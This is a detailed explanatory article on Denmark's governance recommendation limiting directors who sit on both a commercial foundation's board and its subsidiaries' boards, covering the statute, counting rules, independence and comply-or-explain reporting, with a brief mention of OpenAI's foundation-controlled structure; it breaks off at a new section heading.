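# Denmark's recommendation on shared directors between foundations and the companies they control, and its use for charity-controlled AI companies

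## How Danish foundations own companies, and who watches their boards

Foundations control some of Denmark's largest companies, including the drugmaker Novo Nordisk, the brewer Carlsberg and the shipping group A.P. Møller-Mærsk. Such a foundation has a board and a purpose its founder wrote down, but no owners. Since 2014, a national code has recommended that most members of a foundation's board not also serve on the board or in the executive management of a company the foundation controls. Someone who does both is a shared director. A similar question about limiting shared directors now arises at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, where a nonprofit foundation has controlled a commercial company since a restructuring in October 2025.

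### What the founder gives up

Denmark's Act on Commercial Foundations (*Bekendtgørelse af lov om erhvervsdrivende fonde*, Retsinformation, consolidated text of March 2025) opens by defining a commercial foundation (*erhvervsdrivende fond*) as a legal person with its own wealth, irrevocably separate from the founder's. The wealth must serve one or more purposes the founder sets out in the articles, and a board must be able to pursue those purposes for many years. A management independent of the founder decides how to use the money, and no person or company outside the foundation has title to any of it. The foundation must also do business, either directly, for instance by selling services or letting property, or by controlling a company that does.

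An industrial foundation, also called an enterprise foundation, is a commercial foundation that holds a controlling stake in a company. The *FAQ* from Copenhagen Business School's Center for Corporate Governance compares foundations to the irrevocable trusts of common law. The comparison is roughly right, but a foundation legally owns its property itself, whereas trustees hold the property of a trust.

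Thomsen (2026) writes in *Hvad viser forskningen om den danske fondsmodel som ejerform?* that a founder or founding family typically transfers its shares to the foundation so that the company can keep developing and stay independent. Heirs cannot then inherit the shares or divide them up, and the founder cannot take them back. Under the Act, the founder and close relatives may not form a majority of the foundation's board unless the supervising authority agrees. The founder's lasting influence lies in the articles, which bind every later board.

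Thomsen observes that few people are willing to give away most of a fortune, not least because their children may be disappointed. High Danish taxes on private wealth once made the choice easier, since the money would often have gone to the tax authorities otherwise, but many of the big foundations are older than those taxes. The brewer J.C. Jacobsen set up the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876. As far as Thomsen knows, it was one of the first of its kind anywhere, and other Danish company owners may have copied it.

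Industrial foundations usually have two purposes. Rasmussen (2026) writes in *Erhvervsdrivende fonde og deres betydning for Danmark* that the articles normally oblige the foundation to keep a particular company and look after its survival, and that nearly all commercial foundations also have one or more charitable purposes. Some also support employees or the founder's family. The company pays tax on its profit, and the foundation can spend what it receives on causes such as research, hospitals and culture. In 2024 commercial foundations granted 19.6 billion kroner to charitable causes, more than 70% of all charitable grants by Danish foundations that year. Both purposes draw on the same profits, so the foundation's board has to weigh keeping money in the company, for example to pay for a factory, against giving it to a cause such as a university laboratory.

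### How much foundations own

Denmark had 1,447 commercial foundations on 31 December 2025, according to *Årsberetning 2025* (2026), the annual report of the Danish Business Authority (Erhvervsstyrelsen). But Thomsen estimates that fewer than half of them, perhaps 400 to 500, own companies, and that many of these own little more than a property firm held as an investment. The rest include many small, semi-public institutions such as seamen's homes. About 100 large foundations account for more than 95% of the economic activity, so debates about foundation governance are mostly about them.

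Foundation-owned companies make up more than half the total value of the Danish stock market, by Thomsen's figures, and provide more than 6% of Danish employment. He puts their share of value added in the whole economy at over 12%. Rasmussen's figure is 18%, but that is a share of the private sector in 2023, excluding financial companies, and it includes some firms that philanthropic associations control. She counts 1,310 controlled companies, which together account for 24% of Danish exports. The 20 companies with the most employees produced 88% of the group's value added, and two industries, transport and pharmaceuticals, produced 70%.

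Foundations also own companies outside Denmark, such as Bosch in Germany and Rolex in Switzerland, and Germany and the Netherlands have far more industrial foundations than Denmark does. Denmark, though, seems to have more large foundation-owned companies for its size than any other country, and Thomsen knows of no other country with an act of parliament written specifically for commercial foundations.

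### The Act, the Committee and the code

Denmark had no general law on foundations before 1985, according to Feldthusen (2026), *Et rids over udviklingen i de civil- og skatteretlige regler*. Foundations needed no board, minimum capital or public accounts, and founders could choose whether to apply for state supervision. The first Act, in 1985, made supervision compulsory but divided it among ministries according to each foundation's main purpose. A government committee reviewed the rules in 2012, and Parliament passed a thorough reform in June 2014, whose aims included more independent boards and more openness. The reform placed all commercial foundations under the Danish Business Authority, which is called the Foundation Authority in this role.

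The 2014 Act took effect on 1 January 2015 and in many places replaced special foundation law with rules from company law, according to the legal handbook *Fondenes retsforhold*. Company law relies heavily on the general meeting of shareholders, which a foundation does not have. A code of conduct, the Recommendations on Foundation Governance, covers part of this gap. The Danish Committee on Foundation Governance first issued the code in 2014, revised it in 2020 and adjusted it in 2025, according to the journal article *Justerede anbefalinger for god fondsledelse 2025* (2025). The code is soft law, but each year a board must state publicly, for every recommendation, either that it complies or why it does not and what it does instead.

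### From the foundation's board down to the company

In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect the board at a general meeting and can replace it there, and the board hires and supervises the executives. A foundation-owned company works the same way, except that its main shareholder is a foundation. The foundation's board decides how to vote the foundation's shares, and if those shares carry a majority of the votes, it also decides who sits on the company's board.

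The chain of control begins with the foundation's board and ends with an operating company, which runs the business and has its own board and executives. Some foundations put a holding company in between, with a third board. A holding company that only owns the companies beneath it is a pure holding company. When the foundation owns all of a pure holding company, the code is less strict about shared directors there, because they have no separate business to oversee.

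A foundation can keep control of a company without supplying all its capital. When a company needs more money than its foundation can supply, Feldthusen explains, the foundation usually asks the Foundation Authority for permission to reduce its stake. The Authority agrees if the company's situation justifies it, but usually requires the foundation to keep its controlling influence. The company usually splits its shares into A shares with many votes and B shares with few, both with the same right to dividends. Investors can then buy B shares on the stock exchange and supply much of the capital, while the foundation still wins every ordinary vote. These outside shareholders may complain, but they cannot replace the board against the foundation's wishes.

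A foundation is supposed to use this power. The Committee on Foundation Governance (2025), in *Anbefalinger for god Fondsledelse 2025*, calls this engaged ownership. The foundation contributes to the management of its companies by appointing members of their boards, votes at their general meetings and serves as a stable base for their long-term development. Its board must follow how the companies are doing and keep up a dialogue with their boards. The foundation's directors don't have to take the company seats themselves, since they can appoint other people. But sitting on a company's board is an easy way to stay informed about it, so engaged ownership can encourage shared directors.

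### How directors arrive, and how they leave

A foundation's articles set out how its directors are chosen. Under self-selection, the sitting board elects new members, normally at the meeting that deals with the annual accounts. Other articles give an outside party, such as a public authority, the right to appoint one or more directors, and a foundation can combine the two methods. Employees also elect members to some boards, and the Act does not count these members toward the minimum of three. All directors have the same duty to serve only the foundation's purpose and interests, regardless of who chose them.

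The Act also bars a subsidiary's managers, including its board members, from appointing directors to the foundation that controls it. Without this ban, a company's board could choose the foundation directors who choose the company's board. The ban covers only appointments, so it does not by itself stop the same person from sitting on both boards.

The Committee acknowledges that a board that picks its own successors risks becoming closed and lacking renewal, diversity or needed skills. The code therefore recommends an age limit and terms of two to four years, with reappointment allowed. The Committee recommends the age limit partly because a foundation, unlike an ordinary company, has no owners who can vote out a tired director.

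A director may resign at any time, but only the Foundation Authority can remove one during a term. In the March 2025 text of the Act, the grounds for removal concern the director personally: bankruptcy, conduct that makes the director unworthy of the post, long illness, proven unsuitability, or failure to meet requirements in the law or the articles. If nobody fills a vacancy as the articles prescribe, the Authority appoints the new director.

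These powers are a poor substitute for an owner's. Shareholders can vote out a director because they dislike the director's strategy, whereas the Foundation Authority needs a legal ground. Erhvervsstyrelsen describes its work as supervision of legality, so it does not assess a foundation's ordinary business decisions. It mostly responds to requests from foundations, which need its permission to change their articles, merge, reduce their capital or wind themselves up. It also runs automatic checks on their annual reports and opens some investigations on its own initiative. It opened 291 in 2023, most of them part of a themed campaign, and 32 in 2025. A board that stays within the law and its articles can make mediocre decisions for decades without giving the Authority legal grounds to intervene.

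The rules changed again this autumn. In *Fonde får friere tøjler*, published in the business daily Børsen on 6 September, Eisenberg (2026) reported that Parliament had just adopted an amendment, in force the same month, that gives foundations more freedom over grants and a new duty of disclosure. This matches the bill that the business minister presented in June, *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om erhvervsdrivende fonde* (Erhvervs- og konkurrencekraftsministeren, 2026). The bill lists the grounds for a director's departure in one place and makes the director responsible first for acting on them. If the director fails to see that a ground applies, the Foundation Authority removes the director. The grounds remain personal and do not include poor business results. In presenting the bill, Lidegaard (2026), in *Skriftlig fremsættelse*, also proposed that a foundation should need only the Authority's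 permission to change its purpose or dissolve, where it had previously needed a second agency's consent as well.

### When the same people sit on both boards

Studies have found that foundation-owned companies do about as well as others, though economists would ordinarily expect them to do worse. In the standard account, owners monitor managers because their own money is at stake. As Thomsen points out, the members of a foundation's board do not own the company, do not receive its profits and normally cannot gain by selling it to the highest bidder. The foundation's board is still the only body with both the votes and the duty to hold the company's board to account.

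Suppose a foundation has seven directors, and four of them also sit on the board of its operating company. Under the Act, a foundation's board decides by simple majority unless its articles require more. The four can therefore decide how the foundation votes at the company's general meeting, including on whether the company's board, of which they are members, has done well enough to continue. Holders of B shares can vote against them but will be outvoted. The other three directors have a right to have their disagreement recorded in the minutes. The Foundation Authority has no general power to intervene, because who should lead a company is ordinarily a business judgment. This leaves nobody above the company's board who could replace it for doing its job badly.

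## What the recommendation says and how to count it

The seven-member board in the last example has one shared director too many under recommendation 2.3.5 of the code. In the Committee's 2025 edition, the recommendation is a single sentence followed by a comment. In close translation, the Committee recommends that the majority of a commercial foundation's directors not also be members of the board or executive management of its subsidiary or subsidiaries, unless the company is a wholly owned pure holding company.

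### Who counts as a shared director

The count covers only people on the foundation's board, and the size of the company's board does not matter. If a foundation's chief executive is not one of its directors, the foundation can give the chief executive a seat on the company's board without adding a shared director.

On the company's side, the count includes members of the board and of the *direktion*, the small group of executives formally in charge of the company. English versions of the code translate *direktion* differently. The Bikuben Foundation's *Recommendations on foundation governance* uses "executive board", while the Human Act Foundation's *Recommendations on Foundation Governance* uses "the management", which could suggest that any manager counts. A foundation director who runs a laboratory at the company but belongs to neither its board nor its *direktion* is not a shared director.

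Only current posts count. Someone who retired as the company's chief executive last month and then joined the foundation's board is not a shared director, although that person would fail the code's separate test of independence for three years.

Any subsidiary counts, however small. Two of the Carlsberg Foundation's five directors sit on the board of the brewer, Carlsberg A/S, which is within the limit. But the same five people also make up the whole board of each of six much less prominent companies, including one for researchers' housing, so the Carlsberg Foundation's *Good foundation governance* (2026) lists 2.3.5 as one of two recommendations the foundation does not fully follow. A foundation without subsidiaries has nothing to count, as one Nordic film foundation answered for 2017 on the Committee's standard reporting form, Komitéen for god Fondsledelse's *Skema for "Lovpligtig redegørelse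 om god fondsledelse, jf. årsregnskabslovens § 77 a"*.

### Why a tie fails

Let *n* be the number of directors on the foundation's board and *s* the number of shared directors. The directors without a company post number *n* − *s*, and they have to be a majority:

*n* − *s* > *n*/2, which means *s* < *n*/2.

The largest permitted number of shared directors is therefore the largest whole number below *n*/2.

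| Foundation directors | Most shared directors permitted | Fewest directors without a company post |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 8 | 3 | 5 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 |

If a foundation has eight directors, four shared directors are too many, because the other four are only half the board. In English, "A majority should not be shared directors" can also mean that shared directors should not be a majority, which would allow four out of eight. But in the Danish sentence, "the majority" refers to the directors who do not have company posts. Human Act Foundation counts this way, reporting that three of its five directors hold no post in a subsidiary. The two readings give different answers only when the foundation's board has an even number of members.

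The recommendation is slightly stricter for even-numbered boards. A foundation that expands its board from seven to eight members can't have any more shared directors, so if it already has three shared directors, the new member must be someone without a company post.

### When there is a holding company in between

Suppose a foundation owns all of a pure holding company, which controls an operating company, and the same seven people make up the boards of the foundation and the holding company. The holding company is a subsidiary of the foundation, so without the exception all seven directors would count against the foundation and it would fail the test.

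According to the comment, where the exception applies, 2.3.5 concerns only the relationship between the foundation and its operating company or companies, so seats in the holding company are not counted. If three of the foundation's seven directors sit on the operating company's board or in its executive management, the foundation follows the recommendation, because the other four are a majority. If a fourth joins them, it no longer does.

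The Committee sees less risk when a foundation and its pure holding company have identical boards, since the holding company runs no business of its own. The exception applies only while the holding company is both pure and wholly owned by the foundation. If the foundation sold 5% of it to the founder's family, or if the holding company started a factory, all seven seats on its board would then count, even though nobody had joined or left a board.

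### A majority on the company's board

The limit applies only to the foundation's board, so a foundation can follow the recommendation even when shared directors hold a majority on the company's board. For example, a foundation with nine directors might control one operating company, whose board has six seats. If four of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, the foundation follows the recommendation because the other five do not. Yet those four hold two thirds of the company's board seats and can settle anything that board decides by majority.

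On the foundation's board, the same four are one vote short of a majority. The other five can outvote them on how the foundation should use its shares, but only if all five attend and agree. If the foundation's board decides by a majority of the members who vote, the four win at any meeting that two of the others miss.

Conversely, a foundation with three directors, two of whom sit on a company board of twelve, does not follow the recommendation, even though the two hold only a sixth of the company's board seats. They are a majority of the foundation's board, so they could still decide how the foundation votes on the whole company board, which is the situation that 2.3.5 limits. No recommendation in the code caps the share of a company's board that foundation directors may fill.

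### What the wording leaves open

The most obvious gap concerns employee representatives. The code's recommendation on independence excludes directors elected by employees from the calculation of how many members must be independent, but neither recommendation 2.3.5 nor its comment has such a provision.

Suppose a foundation's board has six ordinary directors and three employee representatives, and three of the ordinary directors also sit on the company's board. The foundation meets the recommendation if all nine directors are counted, because up to four may then be shared, but fails if only the six ordinary directors are counted, because exactly half of them are shared.

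Leaving out the employee representatives can also help a foundation comply. If two of the six ordinary directors and all three employee representatives also sit on the company's board, five of the foundation's nine board members are shared and it fails. If only the ordinary directors count, two of six are shared, which is allowed. The literal wording supports counting everyone, since employee representatives are members of the board, but the Committee could easily have said so explicitly.

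A foundation with several subsidiaries could count shared directors for each company separately or for all of them together. Suppose two of its seven directors sit on the board of a brewery and two others on the board of a property company. Counted separately, each company shares two of the seven directors, which is within the limit. Counted together, four of the seven have a post in a subsidiary, which is one too many. The Danish word is *dattervirksomhed(er)*, "subsidiary(ies)", and the bracketed plural does not quite settle which count applies.

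Counting the subsidiaries together seems the better reading, because the recommendation calls for a majority of directors without posts in the foundation's subsidiaries, and only three of the seven directors have no such post. Human Act Foundation reports a single figure for all its subsidiaries. Carlsberg Foundation reports company by company, but it would have to report a departure from the recommendation under either method, because all five of its directors sit on the boards of the smaller companies.

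The recommendation does not cover associated companies, which a foundation can influence but does not control. A foundation with 40% of the votes in a company, and no control over it by other means, could put its entire board on that company's board without affecting the count. The omission is a little surprising, because the independence recommendation mentions associated companies. But a foundation without control cannot decide alone who sits on the company's board, so other shareholders have a better chance of replacing directors who do badly.

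The word "pure" could also be hard to apply. Many holding companies do more than hold shares in one operating company. They may invest spare cash, for example, and the comment does not specify how much investing a holding company can do before it has an operation of its own.

The count can also depend on when it is made. Under the 2014 code's reporting form, boards were to describe the arrangement in force when they presented the accounts, and to mention major changes during the year or afterwards. Under the 2025 code, the report must cover the same period as the annual accounts. Neither instruction specifies how to classify a foundation that had too many shared directors for part of the year, though an honest board would presumably mention it in the report.

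A board with a case like these can consult the Committee's website, where the Committee publishes answers to common questions about particular recommendations. The board can also describe its arrangement in its yearly report, since a foundation that follows a recommendation can add details. Giving the number of directors and the number of company posts would let readers do the count themselves.

### From the 2012 draft to the 2025 code

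The recommendation's wording has barely changed since before the code existed. In December 2012, Erhvervsfondsudvalget (2012), the government committee that reviewed foundation law, discussed *dobbeltposter* ("double posts"), where one person holds posts in both a foundation and its subsidiary. The legal changes it proposed included a ban on subsidiaries appointing foundation directors and a ban on a subsidiary's chief executive chairing the foundation. For shared directors in general, it proposed only a recommendation.

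That recommendation was number 1.3.5 in the draft code, which already included both the majority threshold and the exception for holding companies. Erhvervsfondsudvalget proposed that a majority of a foundation's directors should not also be *ledelsesmedlemmer* ("members of the management") in its subsidiaries, except in a pure holding company that the foundation owned "100%".

The Danish Shareholders' Association (Dansk Aktionærforening) thought a recommendation was not enough. When the government consulted on the bill that became the 2014 Act, the association asked for a ban on any overlap between the people running a foundation and those running its subsidiaries or other affiliated companies. It wanted the ban to cover administrators too, meaning the outside lawyers or firms that many foundations hire to handle their affairs.

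The government replied in *Høringsnotat vedrørende L 154* (2014) that the Foundation Authority could not enforce such a ban because no public register listed administrators. This is a fair objection to including administrators, but it does not explain why the law could not ban overlap among directors and executives alone.

The same memo also discusses majorities in connection with the proposed ban on subsidiaries appointing foundation directors. The Confederation of Danish Industry (DI) objected to the ban because some founders had written a right for the subsidiary to appoint directors into their foundation's articles. The government agreed to exempt existing foundations if the subsidiary chose only a minority of the directors. It argued that the majority would still be independent of the company's managers and could hold them to account. The overlap recommendation uses the same threshold,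 but applies it to the posts directors hold, not to who appointed them.

DI also wanted the future Committee on Foundation Governance to start from the 2012 draft, in order to keep the administrative burden down. The government expected the Committee to take the draft into account. In December 2014 the Committee issued its version as recommendation 2.3.5, which replaced "members of the management" with "members of the board or the executive management" and "100% owned" with "wholly owned". These changes probably clarified the draft without changing its meaning. The memo treats directors and executives, but not administrators, as members of the management in the legal sense, so the old phrase already covered the same posts.

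The recommendation kept the same form in the 2020 revision, judging by Human Act Foundation's English version, which appears to follow the 2020 edition. The 2025 sentence differs from the 2014 one only by a hyphen, with *dattervirksomhed(-er)* becoming *dattervirksomhed(er)*. *Justerede anbefalinger for god fondsledelse 2025* describes two recommendations that the 2025 revision added elsewhere in the code, neither of which affects the count of shared directors. One is on disclosing dealings with affiliated companies, and the other is on electing the chair and deputy chair.

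### Independence is a separate test

Recommendation 2.4.1 is that at least a third of the foundation's directors, not counting any employee representatives, should be independent. A director is normally not independent if, for example, they founded the foundation, have served it for more than twelve years, have been an executive or senior employee of the foundation or a major subsidiary in the past three years, or manage an organisation that regularly receives substantial grants from the foundation. The list of criteria is not exhaustive, and the board is supposed to look at substance over form.

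The one-third figure is new. The 2012 draft recommended that "a share" of the board be independent, and the 2014 code had "an appropriate part". Both included a scale of minimum numbers by board size. *Justerede anbefalinger for god fondsledelse 2025* calls the one-third rule a clarification, but for some boards it is stricter than the 2014 scale. A board of four used to need one independent director and now needs two. Boards of seven or eight now need three instead of two, and boards of ten or eleven need four instead of three.

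The list does not include sitting on a subsidiary's board. When the Committee consulted on the 2020 revision, the law firm HjulmandKaptain suggested treating a subsidiary's board members in the same way as its executives, including for three years after they leave (*Høring vedr. udkast til justerede Anbefalinger for god Fondsledelse*, 2020). The 2025 list still covers only executives and senior employees. The comment leaves it to the foundation's board to decide whether a director who also sits on the board of a major subsidiary or associated company counts as independent.

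This discretion fits poorly with another item on the list, under which a director is not independent if, within the past five years, they received "larger" remuneration from a subsidiary in any capacity other than as a member of the foundation's board. A fee for sitting on the subsidiary's board seems to qualify. The code does not define "larger", so a foundation could reasonably treat a modest fee as harmless, but it would be hard to justify treating the fees at a big listed company that way.

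A foundation can satisfy 2.3.5 and 2.4.1 without having a single director who is both independent and free of company posts. Suppose four of nine directors sit on the operating company's board, and the foundation's board considers three of them independent. The other five have no company posts, but each has served for more than twelve years, so none of them counts as independent. Both recommendations are met, because a majority of the board has no company post and a third of it counts as independent. Such a foundation would be unusual, and a close look at the three directors' fees might show that they are not independent. But the example shows that someone told a board is "one third independent" still knows little about how many of its members also help to run the company.

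The Act has its own independence requirement, which the criteria in 2.4.1 do not govern. Erhvervsstyrelsen (2023) found that every director of two foundations also sat on the board of the only organisation receiving their grants. It concluded that the boards lacked the independence the law requires and ordered an end to the complete overlap. Recommendation 2.3.5 would have covered this case only if the recipient had been a subsidiary.

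### Pay from the subsidiary

A shared director may receive a fee from each board. The foundation can pay only for work done in the foundation, so any payment for the company seat has to come from the company. Under recommendation 3.1.1, the foundation's directors should receive fixed pay. The 2012 draft already recommended this, and the 2025 code states explicitly that the pay should not be variable.

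The comment extends the principle to the subsidiary. A foundation director who also sits on a subsidiary's board should not receive a bonus or other incentive pay there, because such pay could give the director a personal interest that conflicts with the foundation's purpose and long-term interests. For example, a shared director who gets a bonus when the company's annual profit passes a target would have a reason to put off spending on research that would benefit the foundation ten years later.

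The comment also advises against paying foundation directors or executives wholly or partly in shares in a subsidiary, whether or not they have a post there. The advice on bonuses is narrower and mentions only foundation directors who sit on the subsidiary's board. Its wording would not cover a company executive who joined the foundation's board but had no seat on the company's board, even though executives are usually the ones with large bonuses.

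The comment also does not recommend that directors sell shares they already own. A foundation director could buy shares in a listed subsidiary, or keep ones acquired earlier, and have much the same personal stake as someone paid in shares. The code addresses this by recommending, in 2.3.4, that the foundation disclose each year whether each director owns shares, options or similar rights in the foundation's subsidiaries or associated companies. The 2014 version of that recommendation did not include share ownership.

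## What the law requires and how "comply or explain" works

The Act on Commercial Foundations has no rule like recommendation 2.3.5. If all of a foundation's directors also sit on the board of its operating company, the foundation departs from the code, but the overlap alone does not normally break the law. The Act restricts a few posts and regulates who may appoint whom. The main rules on posts are in section 37. The consolidated text at Retsinformation is no. 321 of 20 March 2025. Parliament amended the Act this autumn, but the business minister's bill proposed no change to section 37.

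### Posts the Act restricts

Under section 37(5), the chair and deputy chair of a foundation's board may not be executives of a subsidiary, or of any other company whose operations and finances the foundation and its subsidiary significantly influence. The Foundation Authority can consent to an exception only in unusual cases.

| Post on the foundation's board | Seat on a subsidiary's board | Executive post in a subsidiary |
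|---|---|---|
| Chair or deputy chair | Allowed | Forbidden unless the Authority consents |
| Other director | Allowed | Allowed |

The foundation's chair can therefore also chair the company's board. A foundation would satisfy section 37 even if its chair and deputy chair sat on the company's board and its other five directors were all company executives.

Under section 37(3), executives of the foundation itself may not make up most of its board, and none of them may be its chair or deputy chair. Parliament could have set a similar limit for people who hold posts in subsidiaries, but it left those posts to the code.

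### Who may appoint whom

Section 37(4) bans a subsidiary's managers from appointing the foundation's directors, so appointments can run only from the foundation down to the company. The ban applies to the management as a body and to each of its members, and it also covers companies that the foundation significantly influences but does not control.

The ban is awkward to apply to shared directors because, when a foundation's board elects its own new members, a shared director who votes is literally a member of a subsidiary's management helping to appoint a foundation director. The Act is presumably meant to stop people from appointing directors in their capacity as company managers, while letting them vote as foundation directors. Otherwise a self-selecting board whose members all had company posts could never elect anyone, and the code treats such boards as lawful. But on this reading the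 ban does little when most of the board is shared. Four shared directors on a board of seven can choose the foundation's next directors, as long as they do so at the foundation's meeting and not the company's.

The Act is stricter with directors elected by employees. Under section 64, they may not take part in choosing new board members unless the articles allow it.

### Independence from the founder

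Section 1 requires independence from the founder, and this extends to major donors because the Act treats them as founders. Section 40 sets numerical limits that cover part of this requirement. Besides the limit on the founder's family, there is a similar one for the owners and managers of a company that founds a foundation.

The Act's closest rule to the overlap recommendation is the one on founding companies. In the March 2025 text, "the majority of" the founding company's management, together with their close relatives, may not make up the majority of the foundation's board. Suppose the company has twelve managers and four of them hold four of the foundation's seven board seats. They are a majority of the board but only a third of the company's management, so this wording arguably did not cover them. The 2026 bill deletes the quoted words, which seems to close the gap.

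If that company is also the foundation's subsidiary, the statute has nearly the same effect as recommendation 2.3.5. It is slightly more lenient, because four managers on a board of eight are not a majority and the Authority can grant exceptions. But many industrial foundations were founded by a person or a family, and in those cases the limit applies to them rather than to the company's managers. A subsidiary presumably doesn't become a "donor" by paying dividends, because the foundation receives the money as a shareholder.

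The general requirement of independence can go further than these counts, as in the Authority's 2023 order to the two foundations that shared all their directors with their grant recipient. But that case did not concern control of a subsidiary.

### When a director has a conflict of interest

Section 51 bars directors and executives from both discussing and voting on certain matters, but only agreements and lawsuits. The bar covers any agreement between the foundation and themselves and any lawsuit against them. If the agreement or lawsuit involves someone else, the bar applies only if they have a substantial interest that could conflict with the foundation's. The 2026 bill splits these rules into two subsections without changing their substance.

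If the foundation is about to lend money to its operating company, a shared director who owns many shares in the company and would gain from a cheap loan probably has to stay out of the decision. The requirement is less clear for a shared director who only draws an ordinary fee from the company, because the Act does not specify whether a board seat is itself a substantial interest.

The foundation board's decision on how to vote at the company's general meeting usually involves no agreement or lawsuit, so section 51, as worded, lets shared directors help decide whether the foundation should re-elect them to the company's board. They must still serve only the foundation's interests, and section 63 forbids decisions that are obviously likely to give anyone an improper advantage at the foundation's expense. But re-electing a mediocre company board would rarely be a clear enough case for section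 63 to forbid it.

Even where section 51 applies, a mostly shared board may have trouble using it. If the foundation considered suing the company's directors, its four shared directors would have to stay out of the decision, leaving three of seven. Under section 53, a board can decide only when more than half its members are represented. The Act does not specify how to count members with a conflict, and a foundation has no general meeting to take over the decision. The comments in the Komitéen for god Fondsledelse code describe a similar deadlock over pay, in which a foundation's board cannot award a bonus to all its members because they all have a conflict.

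The overlap recommendation happens to prevent the problem. If most directors have no company post, they can form a quorum by themselves, because a quorum is more than half the board unless the articles require more.

### What the Foundation Authority can order

The Authority's broadest power, in section 24, is to order a foundation's management to correct a breach of the Act, rules made under the Act, or the foundation's own articles. It can also demand information, call for a board meeting, and appoint investigators or an extra auditor at the foundation's expense. In special cases, it can order the board to dismiss an executive who clearly falls short of what the job requires.

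The Authority cannot order a board to follow recommendation 2.3.5, because the code is not part of the Act or the articles. Holding a seat on the company's board is also not among the grounds for removing a director in sections 44 and 45.

A founder can make the limit binding by writing it into the foundation's articles. If the articles required most directors to hold no post in a subsidiary, a board with too many shared directors would be in breach, and the Authority could order it to comply. An existing foundation could add such a clause, but its board would have to propose the change and the Authority would have to allow it, so a board made up mostly of shared directors could avoid the limit by not proposing it.

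### How a board reports

The duty to report came with the 2014 Act, according to *Justerede anbefalinger for god fondsledelse 2025*, and it applies to foundations of every size. Under section 60, the board must answer two questions about each recommendation the foundation does not follow:

1. Why has it chosen a different arrangement?
2. What has it arranged instead?

The Committee publishes a voluntary form for this and advises foundations to download a new copy every year. An older edition, Komitéen for god Fondsledelse's *Lovpligtig redegørelse for god fondsledelse*, contains the June 2020 recommendations, and a new form applies to financial years beginning in 2025 or later. Using the same layout each year makes it easier to compare foundations and to notice when a board has copied last year's explanation.

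Under section 77a of the Financial Statements Act (*årsregnskabsloven*), a foundation can print its report on the code in its annual report, or put it on its website and give a precise reference in the annual report. According to the form, the web address must lead directly to the document, so a link to the foundation's front page is not enough. Under the 2025 code, the report or the reference can be in either the management's review or the notes to the accounts. The 2026 bill removes the notes option from section 77a, leaving only the management's review. It also exempts foundations in liquidation from reporting on the code.

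The foundation publishes the report with its accounts, which the board approves at its annual accounts meeting. The directors who wrote the explanation also approve the annual report, whereas shareholders in an ordinary company could question the board at that point.

The board has to report only on the recommendations, not on the Committee's comments. This matters for shared directors because the advice against bonuses from a subsidiary appears only in the comment to recommendation 3.1.1. A board can follow the recommendation, which concerns pay from the foundation, and leave such a bonus out of its explanation. Recommendation 3.1.2 partly makes up for this because it calls for the foundation to disclose the total each director receives from the foundation and its subsidiaries.

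### Explaining counts as complying

A foundation that departs from 2.3.5 and answers both questions complies with the code, because a board may comply by either following a recommendation or explaining its departure. The Committee uses separate Danish verbs for following a recommendation (*følge*) and complying with the code (*efterleve*). It states that a departure is not a breach of the rules.

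A poor explanation is a different matter. Section 60(2) lets the Authority order a board to account for how it has dealt with the recommendations. The code lists four situations in which it can do so:

- the board has not addressed one or more recommendations
- the board has departed from a recommendation without explaining why
- the explanation is obviously groundless or meaningless
- the board has explained the departure but not what it has arranged instead.

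In the earlier example, four of the foundation's seven directors sit on the operating company's board. The foundation's board might write that it considers its composition appropriate given the directors' long experience. This is inadequate because experience may be a reason to have these people as directors, but it does not explain why four of them need company seats, and the board has not described any alternative arrangement. The Authority could order the board to answer properly.

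An adequate explanation could be short. The foundation's board might report that the company is building a factory that will use much of its capital, and that a fourth foundation director, an engineer, has joined the company's board to follow the project. The three foundation directors without company posts would review the company's results and recommend how the foundation should vote in the company's board elections. The four shared directors would abstain from votes on their own re-election, and the engineer would leave the company's board when the factory opens in 2028. Readers could then understand why the engineer joined, see which safeguards replace the missing separation between the boards, and check in 2028 whether the engineer has left.

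Most doubtful cases probably lie between these two. For example, the foundation board might write that it wants most of its members to know the company at first hand, and that instead of following the recommendation, all its members review the company's results once a year. The board has then answered both questions. The arrangement is weak because four of the seven reviewers sit on the company board they are reviewing, but the explanation is hard to call obviously groundless or meaningless, so the Authority would have little reason to step in.

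### What happens when the reason is weak

An order under section 60(2) can force the board to write a better explanation, but the four directors keep their seats. The promises in a good explanation are not binding in themselves either. If the engineer is still on the company's board in 2029, the foundation has to report again that it departs from the recommendation, perhaps with a new reason.

Codes for listed companies also rely on "comply or explain", but shareholders who find a company's explanation weak can vote against its directors or sell their shares. A foundation has no shareholders. Outside investors in its listed subsidiary can sell their B shares, which may embarrass the foundation and lower the value of its holding, but they cannot vote on who sits on the foundation's board.

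The process puts the overlap on record, with a reason that journalists, grant recipients, politicians and the company's other shareholders can criticise. It also makes the board consider the question every year. This may be enough for a foundation that cares about its reputation, but a board that doesn't mind criticism can repeat a poor but intelligible reason indefinitely.

### Why the Committee prefers a recommendation

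The Committee argues that recommendations are the best way to regulate good foundation governance. Statutes typically set a minimum, but recommendations can aim for best practice because a foundation with good reasons may depart from them. They are also easier to update. Foundations differ so much that no single solution is necessarily right for all of them. The comment to recommendation 2.3.5, on shared directors, likewise says that every governance model has advantages and drawbacks, so a board should keep reconsidering the one it has chosen.

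This is a convincing argument against an absolute ban. A foundation with three directors and one small property company might have to recruit another person just to meet the limit, and the extra separation between the boards might achieve little. But Parliament could have passed a limit with exceptions. The Act already works this way for a foundation chair who wants an executive post in a subsidiary, and for a founder's family that wants a majority of the board. In both cases the foundation needs the Authority's consent before it departs from the rule, whereas under the code it only has to explain the departure afterwards.

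Such a limit would require the Authority to judge which foundations have good business reasons for sharing directors, although its job is to supervise whether foundations comply with the law. Recent policy has also moved in the opposite direction. Lidegaard presented the 2026 bill mainly as a way to reduce the burdens on commercial foundations, and its explanatory notes describe several of the changes as shifting responsibility for sound management to the boards.

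However, the same bill shows that matters covered by the code can become law. The 2025 code introduced a recommendation to disclose significant dealings with companies in which, for example, a foundation director is a manager or owns at least 5%. The bill extends the statutory duty to disclose such dealings and uses the same 5% threshold for companies that directors or their partners own. The change applies to financial years beginning in 2027 or later. The bill also names subsidiaries, so a loan from a foundation to its operating company would be covered even if they share no directors. Eisenberg reported that a partner at the accounting firm PwC had warned that a new disclosure duty in the reform could create confusion and needless bureaucracy. Parliament was willing to put more disclosure into statute, but it left the number of shared directors to the code.

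## Why the code wants distance between the two boards, and the case for shared directors

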